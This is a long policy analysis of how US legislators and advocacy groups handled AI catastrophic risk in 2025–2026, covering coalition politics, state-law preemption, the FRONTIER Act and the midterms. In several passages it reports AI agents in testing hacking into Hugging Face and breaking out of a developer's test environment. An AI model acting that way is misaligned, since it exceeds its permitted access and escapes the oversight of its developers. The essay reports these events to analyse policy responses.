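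The data center moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 lends some support to Leicht's fear about drift. Their ban would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective," share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for offering no path to an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quoted Leicht's remark that environmental and labor groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies."

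The bill's summary still cites Hinton's estimate of the danger of extinction. A ban on new data centers would also slow the training of larger models, whatever its supporters' motives. Transformer conceded that populism might be the only way to get existential risk considered, because technical rules strong enough to matter had little chance in Washington.

Opponents have also tried to discredit safety advocates by association, as Leicht predicted. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, according to Transformer. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers," and that David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial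 Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. It is unclear whether any of this changed a legislator's mind. The suspect wrote about extinction, so the episode also counts against the radical fringe of the extinction campaign, whether or not advocates bundle that cause with others.

### Credibility and shared slogans

The forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) makes a different objection, that people are less likely to believe advocates who also campaign on other issues. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns about it on television and before Congress, but also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she still has attention for housing. The essay accepts that advocates must take part in the politics of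 treaties, licensing and control over computing power. It calls everything else "hobby politics" and argues that this makes the whole movement less credible to people who disagree.

The essay objects to advocates giving opinions on subjects such as housing, immigration and the Middle East, not to their talking about chatbots and children. A campaigner who warns about both suicidal teenagers and loss of control is criticizing the same industry, and sometimes the same model. In terms of the analogy, she is pointing to fragments that have already landed. But a weaker form of the doubt still applies. If an advocate says that everyone may die within ten years and then spends a year on age checks, a senator may reasonably ask whether she means it.

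Nobody appears to have tested whether bundling dilutes catastrophic-risk advocacy. One reader of Transformer argued that Sanders's attention to energy bills instead makes him more believable on extinction, because nobody suspects him of advertising AI's power on the industry's behalf.

Both sides cite the climate movement. According to the essay, climate campaigners had a universal message and a popular symbol in the polar bear, but still became one side of a partisan fight. Fossil fuel companies spent decades portraying the issue as left-wing, and activists helped them by taking up other left-wing causes. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that the movement's variety had been a strength, because groups with different methods all wanted to limit warming. She was unsure whether people worried about copyright, jobs or extinction could agree on a comparable goal. Minh Nguyen,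 who left climate activism for AI safety, expected passionate allies who understood AI poorly to overwhelm the experts, and cited the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

Some people in AI safety use the term "conflationary alliance" for a coalition whose members share a slogan but mean different things by it. A parent who demands "safe AI" may want a chatbot that never encourages self-harm. A truck driver may want to keep his job, and a researcher may want proof that people can control a superintelligent system. A government can satisfy the parent and announce that it has made AI safe without addressing the researcher's concern.

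How much this matters depends on which policy the researcher thinks is necessary. If it is a whistleblower law or a testing program, legislators can vote for it for different reasons, and the misunderstanding does little damage. But some advocates believe that only drastic steps would help, such as an agreement with China to stop frontier development or strict limits on private ownership of AI chips. A senator who thinks AI safety means better-behaved chatbots will not vote for those steps, however large the coalition behind them, so these advocates have more reason to avoid bundling than those who want modest measures.

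### The exemption argument

Attempts in Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws are the most concrete test of dilution. Child safety was the most popular reason to oppose preemption. If supporters of preemption exempted state laws on children, they might satisfy most of their opponents and still override the laws on catastrophic risk. Advocates of those laws would then have helped build a coalition whose other members could settle without them.

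Supporters of preemption first tried this with the Blackburn–Cruz compromise of June 2025, which exempted some children's laws but not laws on the largest models. The main children's groups rejected it. Common Sense Media had worked with the two senators for years on online safety, but it said the text would undermine that work and urged the Senate to vote it down. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "a Big Tech immunity bill of epic proportions." The coalition held partly because the exemption was so weak, and these groups might have accepted a better offer. Blackburn's own conditions for accepting preemption, federal laws on children's online safety and privacy, had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

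Trump's December order, which proposed to exempt child-safety laws from a future federal statute, is a weaker test because he could sign it without anyone's vote. Stanford CIS (2025) pointed out that dozens of states had laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that the government could not challenge every state AI law. It would have to pick targets. The Justice Department joined the challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. The 2024 act mainly concerned discrimination by algorithms, not child safety or extinction risk.

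The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, fits the exemption argument much better. Its recommendations to Congress begin with protecting children, for whom it recommends age checks, parental controls and features that reduce the risk of self-harm. It would let states keep "generally applicable" laws protecting children. But it says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," a restriction that would apply to much of what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. States would also be unable to penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

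The framework offers almost nothing in exchange on catastrophic risk. It recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for "potential concerns," in consultation with developers. That recommendation places no duty on the developers, and the framework opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress followed these recommendations, it would remove the states' protections against catastrophic risk without replacing them.

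Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue* said the framework seemed intended to divide the loose coalition worried about AI by offering Republican voters child safety provisions while leaving out biological risk, loss of control and mass job losses. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, more cautiously said the section on children might simply acknowledge a popular issue or might be an attempt to make preemption easier to accept. The framework's text alone doesn't establish the motive, but the effect on state laws would be the same either way.

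### Did the coalition split?

Advocacy groups mostly refused the trade. In March 2026 a coalition opposed a House children's bill, H.R. 7757, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), because the bill would dismantle state protections. The letter quoted a vice president of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who had acknowledged talk of using "a kid's package" to get preemption of state AI laws "across the finish line." The groups replied that preemption was the companies' request, not theirs.

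The White House tried again in June to reach a deal on preemption. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that it met with conservative groups, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and separately with technology companies. Blackburn, whose reversal had ended the 2025 compromise, was now negotiating for the Senate. Her package would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses. Some of the children's groups also pressed for Hawley's GUARD Act, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that wanted the administration to abandon the deal.

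These talks provide the best evidence of dilution. In March, two days before the White House framework, Blackburn released a draft bill that included reporting requirements for frontier developers and proposals on AGI. By June, her package reportedly covered children and performers but not frontier models. Reports of a negotiation are incomplete, and she may have meant to return to frontier models in another bill. But when she had to decide what to ask for, she appears to have chosen the causes she had championed for years.

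But the deal she described would not have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* explained that her version would displace state AI laws only on subjects the federal package covered. Leaving frontier models out of the package would therefore have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. The deal would instead have put state laws on children and likenesses at risk, which is the opposite of what the exemption argument predicts.

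The outcome depended on whether Blackburn's wording survived. Daniel Cochrane, by then at the Institute for Family Studies, told The Daily Signal that some people in the White House wanted broad preemption, which he and his colleagues would oppose (*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*). Other advocates for children withheld their endorsement until they could read the text.

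Meanwhile, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a Democrat who had opposed preemption, was negotiating a different exchange with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter in which groups urged Trahan, until then an ally, to reject any deal with him. Two weeks later she and Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors to check every six months that the plans were being followed.

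Trahan had left the coalition for a bill that would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, not for an exemption on child safety. Many of her former allies objected. More than 130 groups, including a large service workers' union and consumer and environmental organizations, opposed the draft in a letter organized by Demand Progress (*130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). In the letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they granted that transparency from the largest developers was worthwhile but said Congress could require it separately. These groups were willing to delay federal safeguards against catastrophe to protect state enforcement. This is another drawback of belonging to a broad coalition, and the exemption argument leaves it out.

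Not all safety advocates welcomed the trade either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." A later version, the FRONTIER Act, would allow state protections for minors but bar new state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports.

By late November 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Two important coalition members had negotiated separately, but most had not, and neither negotiation had produced the trade the argument predicts, in which catastrophic-risk laws are given up to save children's laws. The White House framework did offer such a trade. The tactic has failed so far partly because children's groups distrusted the exemptions, and a clearly written exemption might do better.

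### Telling legislators about extinction directly

Some campaigners think advocates should tell legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone, rather than bundle that risk with other concerns. ControlAI has done this most systematically, by requesting meetings with members of the British Parliament and asking them to support a public statement. By December 2025 it counted more than 100 supporters across the two houses, roughly 7 percent of Parliament's nearly 1,500 members.

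That is a higher share than the 2 or 3 percent of Congress whose public statements showed clear concern about AI itself. But the figures measure different things, because ControlAI asked British legislators for their support, whereas the count for Congress relied on what members had happened to say. Signing a statement also takes less commitment than sponsoring a bill, and many of Parliament's members sit in the House of Lords and never face voters. The campaign's count is evidence that a blunt warning does not put off every politician, but not of how American senators would respond when the president opposes regulation and the industry funds campaigns against its critics.

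The June 2025 House hearing is a closer test of the case against bundling, because Jill Tokuda took up Mark Beall's warning about superintelligence without first needing to hear a story about chatbots. But Beall had also bundled his warning with another issue by tying the danger to competition with China, which was the committee's subject.

Supporters of the direct approach say that few politicians have ever heard the case. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The post acknowledges that this is a guess by someone whose organization does this kind of work. It also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover." That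 figure is firmer, but it concerns civil society groups rather than legislators.

Even ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, has had to reach some of its audience through people who do not share its fear. Besides holding private meetings, it pays popular video makers to reach the public, and one such video drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

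### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Other critics fear the opposite kind of dilution, in which talk of extinction takes attention from people AI is already hurting. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems. They accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could help each other, but think this becomes impossible once advocates multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. By that calculation, even a 1 percent chance outweighs any injury to someone alive today, however strong the evidence of discrimination or manipulation.

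That is a fair objection to arguments that count future generations, but a person can worry about extinction solely for the sake of people now alive. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1 percent estimate may be badly wrong because, as the paper notes, such probabilities are personal judgments rather than observed frequencies. Even so, a legislator could weigh the risk alongside other dangers to living people.

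The paper also argues that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because it does not threaten their present business. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and accuses executives of using the subject to shift attention from current harm. Their conduct before Congress does not fit this accusation well. Altman avoided mentioning extinction at the 2023 hearing, and Jack Clark left it out of his testimony in 2025.

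Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, makes a more plausible complaint about Washington. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field, so policymakers either embraced "AI safety" or pushed back against it, and that civil rights needed more attention. An administration that dismisses everything called AI safety may also dismiss rules on discrimination. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi did not measure this kind of political hostility.

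Loi and colleagues' example of direct influence on the Senate is a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich of New Mexico in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led Schumer's AI forums, but the road map that followed barely mentioned existential risk.

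## What the turn to catastrophic risk in 2026 shows about 2025

By September 2026, dozens of members of Congress were demanding action on dangers that perhaps a dozen had clearly worried about the year before. The coalition of 2025 may have made this shift easier, since members who already distrusted AI companies over chatbots, jobs and state laws would more readily believe that the companies were losing control of their products. Or new events may have caused the shift, and would have alarmed Congress whatever it had debated in 2025.

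If the coalition made the turn to catastrophic risk possible, most of the people leading it in 2026 should have campaigned on near-term harms before, and they should have started raising catastrophic risk before anything dramatic happened. If events caused the turn, many of the leading people should be newcomers who spoke up after the events and cited them as their reason.

### From April to September

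On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that in ten years "the house is on fire." Neither man was on the researcher's 2025 list of members who took AGI seriously. Other members asked about fake pornography and federal workers' use of chatbots. The mood was partly a response to new technology. Many of those present were already worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was restricting to selected customers because it seemed to be good at hacking.

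On June 4 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, which included rules on catastrophic risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

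Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on September 3 that they would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that he also said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs," a phrase his staff had used in their 2025 report on jobs.

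Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic on September 8 after four months, giving up his equity. He warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Earlier warnings from employees of AI companies had drawn a narrower response. The new warnings brought in members who rarely pressed the subject, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

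In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was already working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the ideas under discussion would allow the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The same part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

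### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
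- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The definition does not mention extinction and would cover it only as the extreme end of a scale that starts at 51 casualties. A developer's duties depend on its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

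| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
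| Very large | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire an organization licensed by the government to check continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

If one of these licensed organizations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes. These powers fill the largest gap in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, under which a company could release a model that had done badly in the government's tests.

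The bill also has gaps. It would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer that promised cures for diseases could argue for tolerating a lot of danger. The licensed organizations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, which removes one reason to be strict. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. But the bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident regardless of the damage, so a developer would still have to report an escape.

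In return for these duties, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people deploy and use AI, and their laws protecting minors.

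The exception for minors resembles the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the White House framework of March 2026, which also spared some children's laws but not those on catastrophic risk. But this time the federal government would take over the states' work on catastrophic risk and could stop dangerous models, a power the White House had not proposed.

AI safety advocates had still objected to preemption in the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on loss of control but told Roll Call that state laws did far more "on issues like child safety and consumer protections." Although he campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, he defended state power with near-term examples, as opponents of the moratorium had done a year earlier.

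### The names on the bills

The table compares some of the leading voices of 2026 with their public records in 2025. "The list" is the researcher's tally of 21 members who took AGI seriously.

| Member | Record in 2025 | Role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Minors, jobs and liability; a bill to test for loss of control; on the list | Opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack; sponsored a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents |
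| Blumenthal | Minors and liability; cosponsored the testing bill; on the list | Demanded information from OpenAI about the attack |
| Sanders | Jobs and the power of technology owners; on the list | Superintelligence ban |
| Lieu, Foster | Advanced AI; on the list | Lobbied for a House select committee on AI; Lieu also wrote the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Moran | Loss of control and China; on the list | AI Kill Switch Act |
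| Houchin | Chatbots and minors | Cosponsored the FRONTIER Act |
| Cantwell | State laws on consumers, children and privacy | Proposed mandatory audits and reports on loss of control |
| Klobuchar, Thune | Not on the list, but had sponsored an AI bill in 2023 | Senate bill on catastrophic risk |
| Cruz | Moratorium on state AI laws | Joined the talks on the Senate bill |
| Luna | Not on the list | Called for a special session of Congress |

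Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders had all pressed near-term harms, but each had also shown concern about AI itself before the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal had written a bill on loss of control in 2025, and Sanders had visited Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026. The three are therefore weaker evidence for the coalition explanation than they first appear. Their careers show that one legislator can hold both kinds of concern, but not that worry about chatbots or jobs produced the worry about catastrophe.

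Lieu, Bill Foster and Moran had raised AGI or loss of control without first campaigning on chatbots or layoffs. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the week news of the attack broke. Few bills take only days to write, so they had probably started it earlier, though the attack may have hurried them. In November, Moran and two Democrats, Don Beyer and George Whitesides, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. Beyer had also been on the 2025 list.

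Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican who wrote two of the four chatbot bills of 2025, is a better test of whether concern for children leads to concern about catastrophe. When she backed the June draft, she warned that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China, and promised that states and parents could still "protect children," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Seven weeks later she made a new argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, pointing out that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

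The attack changed Houchin's argument but not her position. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act's other original sponsors, since all six had supported the June draft. The bill had five cosponsors at its introduction and only 11 by mid-November, though dozens of members had called for urgent action in that period. Some of them may have declined to cosponsor it because of the preemption clause.

Maria Cantwell's position changed more. In 2025 she argued at length against the moratorium without mentioning the RAISE Act, but her 2026 framework would require developers to report loss of control over AI agents and "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems help build more capable ones. She is perhaps the best example of a member who moved from defending consumers and children to addressing catastrophic risk, but the framework doesn't show whether the earlier fight over the moratorium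 or the year's events prompted the change.

Thune and Klobuchar were revising a bill they had introduced in November 2023, WLRN noted. In July, well before Coxon resigned, Thune was promising to address "catastrophic risks."

Cruz is harder to judge. After Coxon's warning he said on television, "This is scary stuff." But he had fought since 2025 to override state AI laws, and the Senate bill would have overridden some of them, so he had a reason to support it even if he was not scared. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, comes closest to being a newcomer to the issue who was moved by events. She asked for the special session in a social media post the day after Coxon resigned, though such a post commits her to little.

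### Events or the coalition

New events explain the breadth and timing of the alarm better than the coalition does. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, but Congress soon returned to other subjects. By September 2026, members could point to AI agents that had attacked a real company.

The attack alone did not cause the wider alarm. In late July a columnist complained in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that people were treating the attack as "a giant oopsie" to learn from without new laws. The wider alarm came seven weeks after the disclosure, when Coxon resigned, giving up money to make the extinction argument itself. September 2026 is therefore also evidence that this argument can move members of Congress once an event has made it believable.

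Most of the developed proposals came from people with an earlier interest in advanced AI or in a national framework for it. If concern had already been widespread and events had only prompted members to voice it, more of them might have had bills ready. Some members who spoke up that month may still have worried privately for years and waited until it was safe to say so.

The 2025 coalition contributed less directly. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, states might not have been able to enforce such laws. Senators who voted to remove it to protect children and musicians also helped preserve state laws that a federal bill on catastrophic risk could draw on, though few of them seem to have intended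 this.

Advocacy groups provide the strongest evidence for the coalition explanation. On September 16, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Consumer Reports joined the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for binding government standards. They mentioned further chatbot protections for children only among "other important measures." Common Sense Media had helped lead the campaign against the moratorium in 2025, and its signature on a letter about the most advanced models suggests that the coalition strengthened the focus on catastrophic risk rather than diluting it. Still, the groups said they were writing because of that summer's incidents and whistleblowers,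 so the letter does not show that they would have put catastrophic risk first without those events.

### The resistance

Donald Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax." He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that he had earlier spoken in favor of kill switches, so he may have objected to new legal duties more than to precautions in general.

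House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His argument has some force against a long pause that China did not join, but less against incident reports and audits. Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the race. Competition with China had been the most common theme in Congress in 2025, but the leaders of the two chambers now drew opposite conclusions from it.

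Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Some of these groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision was his own. Coordination would make his resignation look less spontaneous and more like advocacy, but it would not show whether his warning was true. Cruz had also blamed outside interests when his moratorium collapsed.

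Some critics of the AI companies were also unimpressed. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect. They asked why the government did not use existing laws. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown because they were spending so much money, and they saw the companies' plans to coordinate as the start of a cartel.

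Trump also said that existing authorities were enough, but he wanted to spare the industry, while the two journalists wanted to restrain it. Existing law can punish a company or a person for some kinds of damage after it happens, but it is less able to deal with a system that nobody has released yet, because Congress had passed no law specifically governing AI models or their developers.

A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The House also had only four working days left before the election, which was a more immediate obstacle. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted the Senate to pass a bill for a company-controlled kill switch, but even he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is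 closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. By December 1 they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major one, for the widely quoted total of 56 percent.

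That figure does not measure how many people voted out of fear of extinction. Voters worried about electricity bills, jobs or superintelligence could all have given the same answer. The subject of the question is also uncertain, because Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, described the question as being about data centers alone. Respondents could also call several issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

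A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 gives a better idea of people's reasons, because respondents explained their views in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed a data center in their community. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 10 percent their utility bills, and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Only this last category could easily include fear of extinction, and it could equally include anger about chatbots. The survey came before Coxon's warning, so it would have missed any fear he caused.

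Campaigns followed the same priorities. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, rising utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the worries that candidates of both parties ran on. Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represented voters' fear of losing their jobs and paying more for energy, even though his group campaigns on advanced AI and he had more reason than most to attribute the result to concern about catastrophic risk.

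In Ohio, Jon Husted lost his Senate seat to Sherrod Brown after opponents attacked his support for data center tax breaks. Leading one of the four chatbot bills of 2025 evidently did not protect him.

A few winning candidates had made catastrophic risk part of their platforms. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in California. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, had proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Their victories show that a candidate can hold such views and win in a good year for Democrats, but not that the views won votes.

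### What had become law by December

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI on December 2, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Congress had not enacted the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the superintelligence ban or the Klobuchar–Thune proposal. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By then Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him.

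Her new outline, released on November 19, would make the federal rules a minimum. More protective state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explained. In the original bill's central trade, states gave up their own rules on catastrophic risk for federal ones, and the outline would remove much of that trade. The outline would also extend incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. The changes might satisfy the groups that had opposed preemption, but they could lose Republican votes the bill would need in the Senate.

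Even with their new majorities, Democrats will be four votes short of the sixty usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. National Law Review rated bills on children's online safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass.
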